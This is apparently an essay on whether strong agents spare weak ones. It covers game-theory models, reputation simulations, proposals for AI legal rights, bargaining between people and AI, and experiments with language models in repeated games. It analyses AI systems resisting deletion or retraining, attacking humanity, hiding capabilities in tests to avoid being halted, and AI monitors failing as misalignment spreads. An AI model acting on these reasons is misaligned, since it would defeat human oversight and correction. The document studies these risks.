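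*Report on modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* extends the evidential view to agents with different values in parts of the universe that cannot affect each other. It models their problem as a bargain in which nobody knows exactly what the others value or can do. It shows that all cooperators must maximise the same weighted sum of their goals to reach an outcome that cannot be improved for one without harming another. They must therefore choose the same weights without communicating, and if they weighted goals by power, the weak would get very little.

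This version also has a problem when agents differ greatly in power. A much stronger agent may reason in the same way as a weaker one but have better evidence about whether any other agent is even stronger. The two could then make opposite choices, so the weaker agent could infer little from its own kindness about how the stronger one will behave.

### How likely punishment has to be

The causal version is easier to test with numbers. Suppose A can gain 1 by exploiting a weaker agent, B, and has a 0.05 chance of later meeting a stronger agent, C. If A has exploited B, C punishes A with probability r, and A loses 100 if punished. A's expected loss from punishment is therefore 0.05 × r × 100 = 5r, so A does better to spare B only if r is greater than 0.2.

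The probability r depends on both whether C learns what happened to B and whether C then acts on it. If C has a 50% chance of learning and a 40% chance of acting on what it learns, r is 0.2 and A is indifferent between sparing B and not.

The result also depends on how C treats agents with a good record. A stronger agent that wants A's resources may attack A whether or not A spares B, in which case sparing B gains A nothing. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the answer.

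| Change to the example | Sparing B pays if r is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Exploiting B makes A stronger, so its chance of meeting a stronger agent falls to 0.04 | 0.25 |
| C also attacks 30% of agents that spared the weak, at the same cost to them | 0.50 |
| C arrives 100 rounds later and δ is 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Exploiting B gains 6 | never |

If C arrives more than 160 rounds later, even certain punishment is not enough to give A a reason to spare B. The second row represents a mild form of Hobbes's advice to master others first. If taking B's resources made A so strong that it would never meet a superior, fear of stronger agents would give A no reason to spare B.

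The insurance argument works best when the strong agent loses little by sparing the weak one. If A loses only 0.01 by sparing B, r needs to be just above 0.002. A strong agent with plenty of resources might well accept that loss to leave B alive in a small territory, but it would not have the same reason to give B a fair share.

Supporters might answer that A would lose everything if a vastly stronger agent punished it, a loss of perhaps 1 million rather than 100. The threshold then falls to 0.00002. But with so much at stake, A must also consider the small chance that sparing the weaker agent would lead to the same loss. Some stronger agents might punish A for protecting a species they consider a pest, or might find A easier to defeat because it gave up resources. A would have to know which of the two tiny probabilities was larger, and it has almost no evidence about either.

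To make punishment more likely, *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens* proposes that humanity commit in advance to opposing any artificial superintelligence (ASI) that does not share its makers' values, including any built by aliens. Its author accepts that such a war could waste astronomical resources, because the threat is meant as a signal. Critics replied that civilisations are unlikely to receive each other's signals before they build such systems, and that nobody should assume they will be able to read each other's source code. The commitment would also be hard to keep, because fighting an AI system that has already destroyed its makers will not bring them back, and whoever finds it may prefer to settle.

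### Communities that punish on each other's behalf

In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), Michihiro Kandori studied how a community can enforce cooperation when the same two people rarely meet twice. In his model, players face a new random partner in each round of a prisoner's dilemma and cannot recognise each other. Each player cooperates until a partner defects against them, and from then on defects against everyone. One defection therefore spreads through the group until others defect against the player who started it.

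Kandori's version needed fairly special payoffs, because a victim might prefer not to retaliate in order to prolong cooperation. Glenn Ellison showed in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) that the idea works for prisoner's dilemmas in general if the players are patient enough for the size of the group. If they also see a shared random signal, they can sometimes use it to return to cooperation, so that a few mistakes do not end it permanently.

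Punishment that spreads from one agent to the next does not help a weak party much, because it starts with the victim. After the first defection, the victim defects against anyone it meets, and in a group of ten it has a one in nine chance of meeting the original defector in the next round. If the victim is dead, or too weak for its defection to hurt anyone, the punishment never begins to spread.

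Reputation avoids this problem because bystanders can respond to what they saw. In *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modelled pairs of people in which one can give something up to help the other. A person's score rises when they help and falls when they refuse, and others help only those whose score is high enough. Cooperation can last if the chance of knowing someone's score exceeds the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain. If the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 5, the chance has to exceed 0.2. The threshold is the same in the example with A, B and C, where A loses 1 by sparing B and avoiding certain punishment by C is worth 5 on average.

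*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) reports a similar result for agents that infer what others want from their behavior. Even when these agents played each other only once, cooperation emerged if others could observe what they did.

But in Nowak and Sigmund's model, everyone has a reason to keep a good score because everyone sometimes needs help. An agent that expects to remain the strongest has no such reason. Bystanders also have to know why an agent acted badly. Suppose B exploits A, and a stronger agent C then exploits B as punishment. If D, stronger still, sees only that C exploited a weaker agent, it will punish C. With the payoffs of 3 and 2 from the earlier example, C can expect 3 points if it punishes B and 4 if it spares B. C therefore spares B, so B can exploit A without fear of punishment. To prevent this, D has to know what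 B did to A before it judges C. Each additional level of strength lengthens the history that bystanders need to know, and the victims who could best report it may no longer exist.

A strong bystander may have a more direct reason to step in, because an aggressor that absorbs a weak neighbour becomes a greater threat to everyone else. Bystanders do not always act on this reason. Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus shared power over the Roman world from 43 BC, with Lepidus the weakest. When Octavian removed Lepidus in 36 BC and took over his army, Antony did not intervene. Five years later Octavian defeated Antony at Actium. Antony's good reason to defend Lepidus would have been fear of Octavian rather than any rule about treating the weak well.

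### A simulation with death and unequal power

A programmer who had made a similar argument on these forums tested part of it with a simulation. Good First Issue's *josephius repositories*, an index of open-source code, lists the simulation as Peace Or War Each Round (POWER). POWER changes the repeated prisoner's dilemma in three ways.

- A player's points are also its power, and the payoffs in each match depend on the difference in power between the two players.
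- A player whose points fall to zero or below dies.
- A player that defects first against anyone who is not already an aggressor gets a label as an aggressor, which all later opponents can see.

Three strategies matter most for the results. Opportunist defects against weaker players and plays tit-for-tat against the rest. Enforcer plays tit-for-tat but opens by defecting against aggressors. Avenger plays grim trigger and also punishes aggressors that have never harmed it.

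The default version has 150 players, 60 of which never defect first except against aggressors. On average, about 25% of these 60 survived all 200 rounds, compared with less than 1% of the other players. In a version with 50 Avengers and 50 Opportunists, about 25 Avengers survived on average and no Opportunists did. Without Avengers, a single Opportunist sometimes outlived everyone else, even when Enforcers were present.

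The programmer then replaced the public label with alliances. Players that cooperate with each other become allies, and a player that attacks one of them becomes an enemy of all the victim's allies. In a further test, the other players blamed the victim for half of all first attacks. The cooperative players still usually won. According to the programmer, this is because aggressive players keep attacking their own allies and eventually get blamed for it.

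These results support Hobbes's answer to the Foole, since betrayers usually lost their allies and then died. They are weaker evidence for sparing those who can offer nothing. The programmer chose how many Avengers to include, and Avengers retaliate because their strategy requires it, even when staying out of the fight would be safer. For the insurance argument to work, strong agents must have a reason to adopt such a strategy. When a commenter asked much the same question, the programmer answered that agents would adopt it because it greatly improves their chances of survival. That is true where many others already use it, but a lone Avenger among Opportunists has nobody to avenge it.

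By contrast, *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* reports that in models without such avengers, cooperation became less common as the difference in power grew. This happened in evolutionary models of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and of the snowdrift game, a relative of Chicken in which each player would rather do the work alone than see it left undone. The two results are compatible because the article deals with direct reciprocity, in which only the injured player can respond. Inequality weakens the victim's own threat of retaliation, but in POWER the Avengers can retaliate too.

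The Opportunists in POWER are also easy for the Avengers to stop. An Opportunist attacks as soon as it is stronger than the player in front of it, which exposes it as an aggressor while many other players can still defeat it. A more patient exploiter would cooperate with everyone until it was stronger than all the Avengers combined, so they could not defeat it once its first attack exposed it as an aggressor.

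## Trade and conflict between people and AI systems

A strong agent may also spare a weaker one because trading with it is more profitable than destroying it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein use this idea to argue that the law should let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. Their aim is to protect people, so the proposal doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious or deserve moral concern.

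The proposal covers AI systems that have goals people don't share, can anticipate what others will do, and are moderately powerful. People can't reliably control such a system, but it can't be sure of defeating humanity either.

### Attack or ignore

Under current law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If the system's goals differ from the company's, the company has a reason to delete or retrain it, because any computing time the system spends on its own goals is a loss to the company. The system has a reason to resist, because either would stop it from achieving its goals. The police and the government would take the company's side, so the system has to treat people in general as a threat. Each side also has a reason to destroy the other rather than just weaken it, since an opponent that survives may strike back.

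Salib and Goldstein model this situation as a two-player game between people and an AI system. Each player can either ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. The system's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI system attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AI system ignores | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

These are Axelrod's payoffs multiplied by 1,000, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and both sides attack. Grim trigger can't sustain cooperation here because an attack ends the game.

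The numbers are illustrative, but their order reflects the assumptions that an attacker gains the resources its victim would have used, that fighting destroys some of what the two sides have, and that striking first is better than having to defend. Salib and Goldstein accept that a stag hunt or a game of Chicken might describe the situation equally well. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of these games to escape. They believe theirs is the first formal model of competition between people and AI systems with human-level abilities. *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* (Totschnig, 2023) had already linked the prisoner's dilemma to the possibility that such a system would see people as a threat and try to eliminate them.

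### Why protection from deletion is not enough

In this model, threatening legal penalties would do little to deter the system, because it already expects people to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein therefore consider giving it something to lose. They assume a law that forbids people to delete the system or to change its goals without its consent, but still lets its owner decide what it works on. People then choose between exploiting the system and ignoring it, and the system chooses between attacking and obeying.

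If people exploit the system and it obeys, the system gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. The other payoffs stay the same. The system then does better by obeying than by attacking (1,500 instead of 1,000), and people do better by exploiting it than by ignoring it (3,500 instead of 3,000). This peaceful outcome is the only equilibrium, but it depends on people exploiting the system. If they ignored it instead, the system could get 5,000 by attacking them and only 3,000 by keeping the peace.

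The arrangement also fails under slightly different assumptions. It has to leave the system with more than 1,000 and people with more than 3,000, so the total to divide must exceed 4,000. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no division would satisfy both sides.

Even where a suitable division exists, the system may not trust people to keep to it. Everything the protections give the system comes at people's expense, so people have a reason to withdraw them later. If people expect the system to become more powerful, they may also prefer to attack while they can still win. A system that foresees this has a reason to attack first.

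### Enforceable contracts

Trade is different because both sides gain from it. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use as it likes. Without enforceable contracts, each exchange is a small prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's original payoffs. An honest exchange gives each party 3 points, but if both expect cheating, they don't trade and get 1 each.

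A court changes these payoffs. In Salib and Goldstein's example, if only one party breaks the contract, the other sues and both end up with 2. Each party then does best by keeping the contract, whatever the other does, because it gets 3 instead of 2 if the other keeps the contract and 2 instead of 1 if the other breaks it. Cooperation is therefore rational in the most demanding sense, even if the two trade only once.

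People and the AI system can't solve the larger problem with a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attacker would leave nobody able to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein rely instead on the value of future trade. A one-sided attack brings 5,000 and ends the game, while trade brings 3 in each round. After 1,667 rounds, trade has brought more than the attack would have, with a total of 5,001.

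Repetition's only role in this model is to make attacking less attractive, because the attacker gives up all the trades it could still have made. In the folk theorem, by contrast, repetition lets players punish a defector. Here, the courts remove the gain from cheating within a round, and nobody punishes a successful attacker. The argument can therefore work even if the loser of a war can never retaliate, but only if the loser would have kept offering something worth buying.

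Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade has this effect among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. This evidence concerns groups of people with broadly similar abilities, so we can't infer from it how long a much more capable AI system would keep trading.

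### How patient the parties have to be

The figure of 1,667 rounds ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting would generally just mean more rounds are needed. That is not always true, as this report's own check below shows.

With a discount factor of δ, endless trade is worth 3 / (1 − δ). This is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994.

| δ | Value of endless trade | Rounds until trade is worth more than 5,000 |
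|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 300 | never |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | never |
| 0.9994 | 5,000 | never |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 3,583 |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 1,824 |
| 1 | no limit | 1,667 |

At a discount factor of 0.9994 or below, no number of rounds is enough, because payoffs in the distant future count for too little. A 0.06% chance in each round that trade will stop for some other reason gives even a perfectly patient player an effective discount factor of 0.9994.

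How patient the two sides must be depends on the length of a round. If they trade once a day, a δ of 0.9994 means valuing a payoff a year from now at about 80% of the same payoff today, and many agents are more patient than that. If they trade once a year, the attack is worth as much as 1,667 years of trade. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of contracts, so their conclusion may well hold in practice, but it requires trade to be frequent and its gains to be large compared with what an attacker could seize.

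The trading game leaves out the 3,000 that each side gets from peace without trade in the first matrix. If we add it, trade has to bring in only 2,000 more. That takes 667 rounds without discounting. With discounting, δ must be above 0.9985.

However, the 5,000 is a fixed sum in the model. An attacker that captured power stations and factories could use them in every later round, so patience would also increase the value of the attack, as in the earlier examples of permanent victory. Trade would then deter a very patient attacker only if peace brought in more per round than victory.

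### Whether the two sides would choose peace

Mutual attack remains an equilibrium even when trade is worth more than 5,000, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and 0 by continuing to trade. Salib and Goldstein recognise this and describe the game as a stag hunt. They argue that the two sides should still end up cooperating, because cooperation is better for both and also risk-dominant.

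Trade is risk-dominant only if endless trade is worth more than 6,000. A side that thinks its opponent is equally likely to attack or trade expects 3,000 from attacking and half the value of endless trade from trading. If endless trade is worth 5,500, a side should trade only if it is at least 67% confident that the other side will too. If it is worth 30,000, about 4% confidence is enough. Cooperation is therefore easy to reach when the gains from trade are very large, but not when they barely exceed the gains from an attack.

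Salib and Goldstein think the law could help here too. By granting AI systems the right to trade, people would show that they expect to gain more from trade than from war. A long series of small contracts could then build trust.

In an earlier paper, *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) gave several reasons for doubt by applying Fearon's explanations of war to AI systems with roughly human abilities. In his view, people and AI systems are especially likely to disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody has ever fought such a war, and the two sides may interpret the same evidence differently. Their relative power may also change quickly, since AI capabilities can improve in sudden jumps, and neither side can easily promise to keep to today's terms after such a shift.

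He also points out that people and AI systems may find it harder to limit a war than human enemies do. Human enemies can sometimes respect obvious lines, such as sparing civilians or keeping the fighting within certain borders. An AI system may have no civilians, cities or territory, so the two sides may have nothing comparable to spare. Even if both wanted a limited war, they might not find a limit that each expected the other to respect.

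Goldstein proposes better measurement of AI capabilities, a cap on their growth, and AI systems that analyse information as people do. He also suggests giving AI systems territory, or citizenship in a democracy. Salib and Goldstein would address some of the same dangers by denying AI systems the right to improve or copy themselves freely, or to keep their activities private, because each could upset the balance of power or hide a change in it. They would also grant an AI system rights only if it did not use its wealth to become more dangerous to people. They take no firm position on voting rights.

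### Whether people will have anything to sell

Salib and Goldstein's result also requires that nobody know when trade will end. Suppose both sides know that trade will become worthless after a certain round. In that round, each does better by attacking than by making one last trade for a payoff of 3, and backward induction rules out peace in every earlier round too. If people could foresee that AI systems would stop needing them in ten years, peace might break down long before then.

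The two sides could trade land, minerals or computers for a while, but this stops being useful once each resource belongs to whoever values it most. In the long run, people would have to sell their labour. People may remain better than AI systems at some tasks, such as delicate manual work, but Salib and Goldstein think AI systems will probably overtake them at everything eventually. They argue that even then, comparative advantage could keep human work valuable.

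A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than others would. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but half an hour of her time is worth $500, so she hires Betty.

An AI system can copy itself, so it may never be short of time in the way Alice is. It might be short of chips or energy instead, and which one is scarce matters a great deal to people. Suppose a repair would take chip time worth 50 to the system. A person could do the repair, but needs food and heating that take energy to produce. If the system has more energy than its chips can use, that energy may be worth only 5 to it, and hiring the person saves 45. If it can use the same energy to run extra chips and produce 60, it does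 better to make the repair itself.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI system short of energy would have a strong reason to seize the power supply and let people starve. The economics writer Noah Smith, whose comparative advantage argument they adopt, makes a similar exception for a world where energy can be turned into computing.

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a good wage. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) summarises a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which AI can do any human task with enough computing power. Wages then approach the cost of the computing that would replace the worker, and labour's share of the economy approaches zero as computing expands. The paper adds that if automating essential physical tasks takes enough computing power, people could keep doing them for a long time, which would keep labour's share above zero.

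Other recent models reach mixed conclusions. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), people who coordinate others well keep their jobs alongside far more productive AI systems, while people whose strength is doing the tasks themselves lose theirs, and wages fall for both groups. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows that a firm may give AI a step in which people have the comparative advantage, however large that advantage is, because the cost also depends on how the firm carries out the steps before and after. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes people's remaining advantages, such as checking AI systems' work, as shrinking and provisional.

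### A peaceful bargain and a good one

Even if trade keeps the peace, people may end up worse off than they were before AI. Mohseni (2026) studies this possibility with a bargaining model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. Earlier work on bargaining between people and AI mostly compared peace with war, whereas Mohseni compares the peaceful agreement with life before AI. The two comparisons can give different answers because a bargain guarantees each party only its disagreement point, which is what it would get if talks failed. If an AI system can harm people when talks fail, their disagreement point may be worse than what they had before AI.

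In the model, people and an AI system divide one unit of resources. People get a share x, and their payoff is 1 − e⁻ˢˣ, where s measures how productive they are with their resources. Before AI, they had all the resources and s was 1, which gave them a payoff of about 0.63. AI raises s, so people can now get the same payoff with a share of only 1/s. If s is 10, they need a tenth of the resources.

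The system's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without people. Suppose for now that it does not care about them. If it works with people and gives them a share x of the full output, it keeps a fraction 1 − x. If it works alone, it produces a fraction θ and keeps all of it. It therefore gains from a deal only if x is less than 1 − θ. The table shows what this means for people when s is 10.

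| Independence (θ) | Largest share the system would give | People's payoff at that share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Once θ reaches 0.9, no exchange can make both sides better off than they would be without each other. The system's capability doesn't affect this limit, because greater capability increases what it produces with people and without them in the same proportion. Competition between AI systems for human partners doesn't change the limit either, though it can raise people's share up to it.

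People may do badly even when the system depends on them completely. Suppose θ is 0, but people will keep working as long as they get a share of 0.05, and they would lose half their former payoff if bargaining failed. A system with nearly all the bargaining power offers them that share. This gives them a payoff of 0.39, which is more than the 0.32 they would get by refusing but much less than the 0.63 they had before. The agreement is peaceful and wastes nothing, and both sides prefer it to conflict.

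Mohseni agrees that comparative advantage keeps θ below 1, because people still add something. But to be as well off as before, people must add more than the share they need, which is a tenth in this example. They must also keep the system from getting the same thing elsewhere. If several groups of people can supply it equally well, they undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal.

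A small group that controls something scarce, such as chip production, is in a much better position. In one of Mohseni's calculations, an elite of 5% of the population needs no goodwill from the system to stay at least as well off as before until θ passes 0.92. The rest of the population already needs a good deal of goodwill when θ is 0.5.

People have another source of leverage if they can damage the system when talks fail. Mohseni measures this damage, γ, as a fraction of the system's full output. The largest share the system would give people then rises to 1 − θ + γ, so when θ is 1 and people need a tenth of the resources, they must be able to destroy more than a tenth of its output. Salib and Goldstein mention a similar possibility in a footnote, an automatic mechanism that would destroy valuable resources after an AI takeover.

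But a threat to do a fixed amount of damage matters less to a system as its output grows. Damage of 20 units is 20% of output for a system that produces 100 units, but 2% for one that produces 1,000. Even when such a threat succeeds, the system would be better off if people did not exist, so Mohseni doesn't consider the relationship mutually beneficial.

People and the AI system strike a single bargain rather than play a repeated game, though in one part of the paper they bargain in two periods. Repeating the bargain would give people something to withhold in every round, but once θ reaches 1, the system would lose nothing if they withheld it.

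### How much an AI system would have to care

When people have no leverage left, they can be as well off as before only if the system cares about them. In Mohseni's model, the system gives people's payoff a weight of α, which he calls its alignment, and its own goal a weight of 1 − α, so a system with an α of 0 cares only about its own goal.

Suppose that θ is 1 and the system has all the bargaining power. It will leave people more than they had before only if, at the share they need, it values a small increase in their share more than the output it would give up. This requires α to be above κ / (κ + u′), where κ is the system's output per unit of resources and u′ is people's gain per extra unit at that share. When s is 10, u′ is about 3.7.

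| Output per unit of resources (κ) | Alignment must be above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.965 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 |

The required level of alignment approaches 1, or perfect alignment, as the system becomes more capable. This trend matters more than the individual numbers, which mean little because they depend on the units we use to measure the two payoffs.

This trend depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, as the system becomes more capable, the value it places on an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to the value people place on the same unit. A system whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible might fit this description, but one whose goal is to run a single factory well would not, because it eventually has all the resources it can use.

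The premise can also fail if people's productivity grows as fast as the system's. If s and κ are always equal, the required alignment stays at 0.73. Mohseni doubts that this would last, because people will always need some land, food and energy. He ran the model with thousands of combinations of parameters. Near-perfect alignment was necessary in about 42% of them if the value of the system's goal grew with its capability, and in none if it didn't. These figures depend on the parameter ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

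He also assumes that more capable systems will need people less, have more bargaining power, be able to do people more harm and suffer relatively less from anything people do to them. The first assumption could be wrong if new tasks for people keep appearing. Salib and Goldstein don't dispute that trade wouldn't protect people from a system that needs nothing from them, but they think AI systems could become very powerful before reaching that point. Neither model can predict how long reaching it would take.

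### Problems on the way to independence

Mohseni shows that the commitment problem may lead people to try to stop AI development while they still have leverage, even when continuing could benefit both sides. A binding promise of a good share would solve the problem, but the two sides would have to make it early, while people can still insist on fair terms.

People also have to know when to halt a system, which makes Goldstein's concern about measurement more serious. If they would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, such a system has a reason to hide its abilities in tests, provided that it loses little by doing so and usually succeeds. Even a system that cares about people has this reason if it wants to keep running. Tests would then reveal little about capability, and a system caught hiding its abilities would not necessarily be hostile. Mohseni concludes that people should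 not decide whether to halt a system based on capability alone.

Alignment may not last if AI systems that keep more resources spread faster than those that keep fewer. Suppose aligned systems leave 10% of their resources to people and misaligned ones leave nothing. Without monitoring, the misaligned systems would spread faster. But if monitors catch a misaligned system 30% of the time and take half its resources, it loses 15% on average. This is more than the 10% it gains by leaving people nothing, so misaligned systems die out.

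The outcome can change if the monitors are themselves AI systems, because fewer of them do their job as misalignment spreads. In this example, misaligned systems take over once they make up more than a third of all systems. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

### Leaving people alone or sharing a law

Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that an AI system that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. As Mohseni presents the argument, people who care only about consumption can be satisfied with few resources, so a system with limited goals has little to gain by taking what they have. Barnett's online exchange with Wei Dai partly inspired Goldstein's paper, according to the forum post *Will AI and Humanity Go to War*.

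Mohseni accepts this for a system that can get everything it wants without using anything that belongs to people. If bargaining with such a system failed, people would still be as well off as they were before AI. But a system with insatiable goals would want people's resources too, and it could get them without starting a war by outbidding people for land, energy and materials.

He adds that people may also want to be able to correct an AI system, and a system has a reason to resist correction even if its goals are limited. Barnett's argument is therefore strongest for people who would be content to live comfortably without controlling what AI systems do.

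The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that whether AI systems share human values matters less than whether people and AI systems all accept the same law. People could then live on the income from their property, much as retired people do now. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's proposal, this would not require human labour to remain valuable.

Mohseni agrees that people would be safe if such a law still bound AI systems after people had lost their leverage, but he asks who would enforce it. If the enforcer is another AI system, people's safety depends on whether that system cares about them. If the law is a constraint built into each AI system, it is a form of alignment.

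A supporter of Hanson could reply that AI systems would enforce property law because they would need it to deal with each other. But this would protect people only if the systems could not easily exclude owners who are unable to defend their property, a difficulty the insurance argument also faces.

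## How language models behave in repeated games

Researchers have also run repeated games with large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. A program writes the rules, the payoffs and the moves so far into a prompt, the model replies with its next move, and the program adds the result to the next prompt. The points exist only in this text, so winning or being betrayed has no consequences for the model outside the game. These experiments can show how particular models act under particular prompts, but not whether cooperation is rational or how more capable systems would act with something real at stake. No experiment described here used a model released after mid-2026.

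### A known number of rounds

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models, all released in 2022 or 2023. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gave each player 8 points, mutual defection gave 5, a lone defector got 10 and a lone cooperator got 0. The prompt gave the game's length as ten rounds.

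Backward induction implies that players should defect in every round of such a game. GPT-4, the strongest of the five models, instead cooperated with a copy of itself in all ten rounds, including the last. It also cooperated in every round with a program that always cooperates, although defecting every time would have raised its score from 80 to 100.

When a program defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected in the other nine, just as grim trigger would. GPT-4 scored 90 points and the program scored 10. If GPT-4 had cooperated in every round, it would have scored 72 and the program 82. Continuing to defect earned GPT-4 more only because the program never retaliated.

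Akata and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's unforgiving play depended on the wording of the prompt. They changed the order and labels of the options and replaced points with dollars or coins, but GPT-4 remained unforgiving in nearly every version. Information about the opponent mattered more. GPT-4 started cooperating again after they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. When they told it that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds.

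GPT-4 did worse in a game where two players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. When they match, one gets 10 points and the other gets 7. Otherwise, both get nothing. Alternating between the two choices would earn each player 85 points over ten rounds. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite even when it played against a program that alternated, so the two matched only half the time and GPT-4 scored 50. It could predict the program's moves but didn't use those predictions when choosing its own. Asking it to predict the other player's move before choosing improved its coordination, including with human partners.

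### Changing the chance of another round

A model that follows the theory of repeated games should cooperate more when another round is likely. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) tested this with Axelrod's payoffs. Models played each other and ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and the prompt stated the probability that the match would end after each round. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated.

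| Chance of ending after each round | δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

With these payoffs, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.5, so a self-interested player should defect in the last row. Gemini did so almost every time. Like experienced human players, it cooperated much more when δ was high. GPT-4o-mini cooperated most when δ was lowest, where it had the least reason to. Shorter matches may partly explain this. When the chance of ending is 75%, about three quarters of moves are opening moves, which a player makes before seeing any defection.

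After each of five phases, high-scoring strategies gained copies and low-scoring ones lost them. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, Gemini grew from two copies to 16 out of 24, while GPT-4o-mini lost all its copies. When the chance was 25%, the population of the same strategies didn't change.

Even Gemini did not always follow its own interest. When each round had a 10% chance of being the last, it cooperated in only 70% of its moves against grim trigger and averaged 21.9 points a match. Steady cooperation would have averaged about 29. Some of this gap may be luck, since the two met in only 20 matches of random length and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once.

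The models' training data probably included Axelrod's payoffs and most of the strategies the models faced, so they might have repeated a textbook answer. Payne and Alloui-Cros doubt this, because no published text shows how to play against other language models in a match of uncertain length. They also point out that models from different companies played differently, and that the models' written explanations referred to the length of the match and the opponent's likely strategy.

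These are good reasons to think the models weren't all copying one famous strategy. But "defect if the game will probably end soon" is also a textbook lesson, and a model could apply it without working out the reason for it. Neutral labels for the moves, like those Akata and colleagues used, make the game harder to recognise, but a model can still identify it from the payoffs.

### Language models compared with people

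Several older models cooperated more than people do. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) reports this for Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) reports similar results for five small models that anyone can download: Falcon 7B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi Mini MoE and Qwen 2.5 7B.

Gao and Raffo compared games with a fixed partner to games in which they told the model that its opponent would change between rounds. When partners changed, people cooperated in 28.5% of rounds, while several of the models cooperated in more than 80%. A general tendency to choose the friendlier option would explain the models' behavior better than the threat of retaliation, because the opponents in these games had no memory of earlier rounds. If the models have this tendency, a high cooperation rate is weak evidence that a model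 responds to repetition.

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) compared people and models more directly. The games used Axelrod's payoffs and either lasted exactly 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The models played against 240 classical strategies. Ten people each played against a fixed strategy, an opponent that changed strategy partway through, and the best-performing model.

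Against a fixed strategy, people cooperated 79% of the time and the models 81%. After an opponent changed strategy, people cooperated 62% of the time and the models 67%. People playing against a model cooperated 69% of the time. There were only ten participants, so differences this small may be due to chance.

Singh and colleagues conclude that people sustained more cooperation than the models, but their figures show the reverse. They also report an average payoff of 4.12 for people who cooperated 78.5% of the time. With Axelrod's payoffs, such a player can average at most 0.785 × 3 + 0.215 × 5 = 3.43 points a round, so either at least one of the figures is wrong or they cover different rounds. In their main results, they neither name the models nor separate games with a known end from those without one. The study therefore gives no reliable evidence on whether a known last round makes models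 defect.

### A shared resource with a boss or a king

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, May 2026) tested what happens when one player has more power than the rest. Four copies of the same model share a pool of money that starts at $120. In each of up to 12 rounds, a player can take at most $30. Whatever the players leave then doubles, up to a limit of $120, so together they can take $60 a round without shrinking the pool. If they leave less than $12, the pool is gone for good. A player's payoff each round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the players leave.

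The game has four versions.

- All four players are equal and choose at the same time.
- One player is a boss, who sees what the others take before choosing but has the same $30 limit.
- One player is a king, who also chooses last and can take everything that remains.
- The king also tells the others how much is in the pool before they choose, and can lie about it.

The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds for six of the models.

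| Model | Equal players | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

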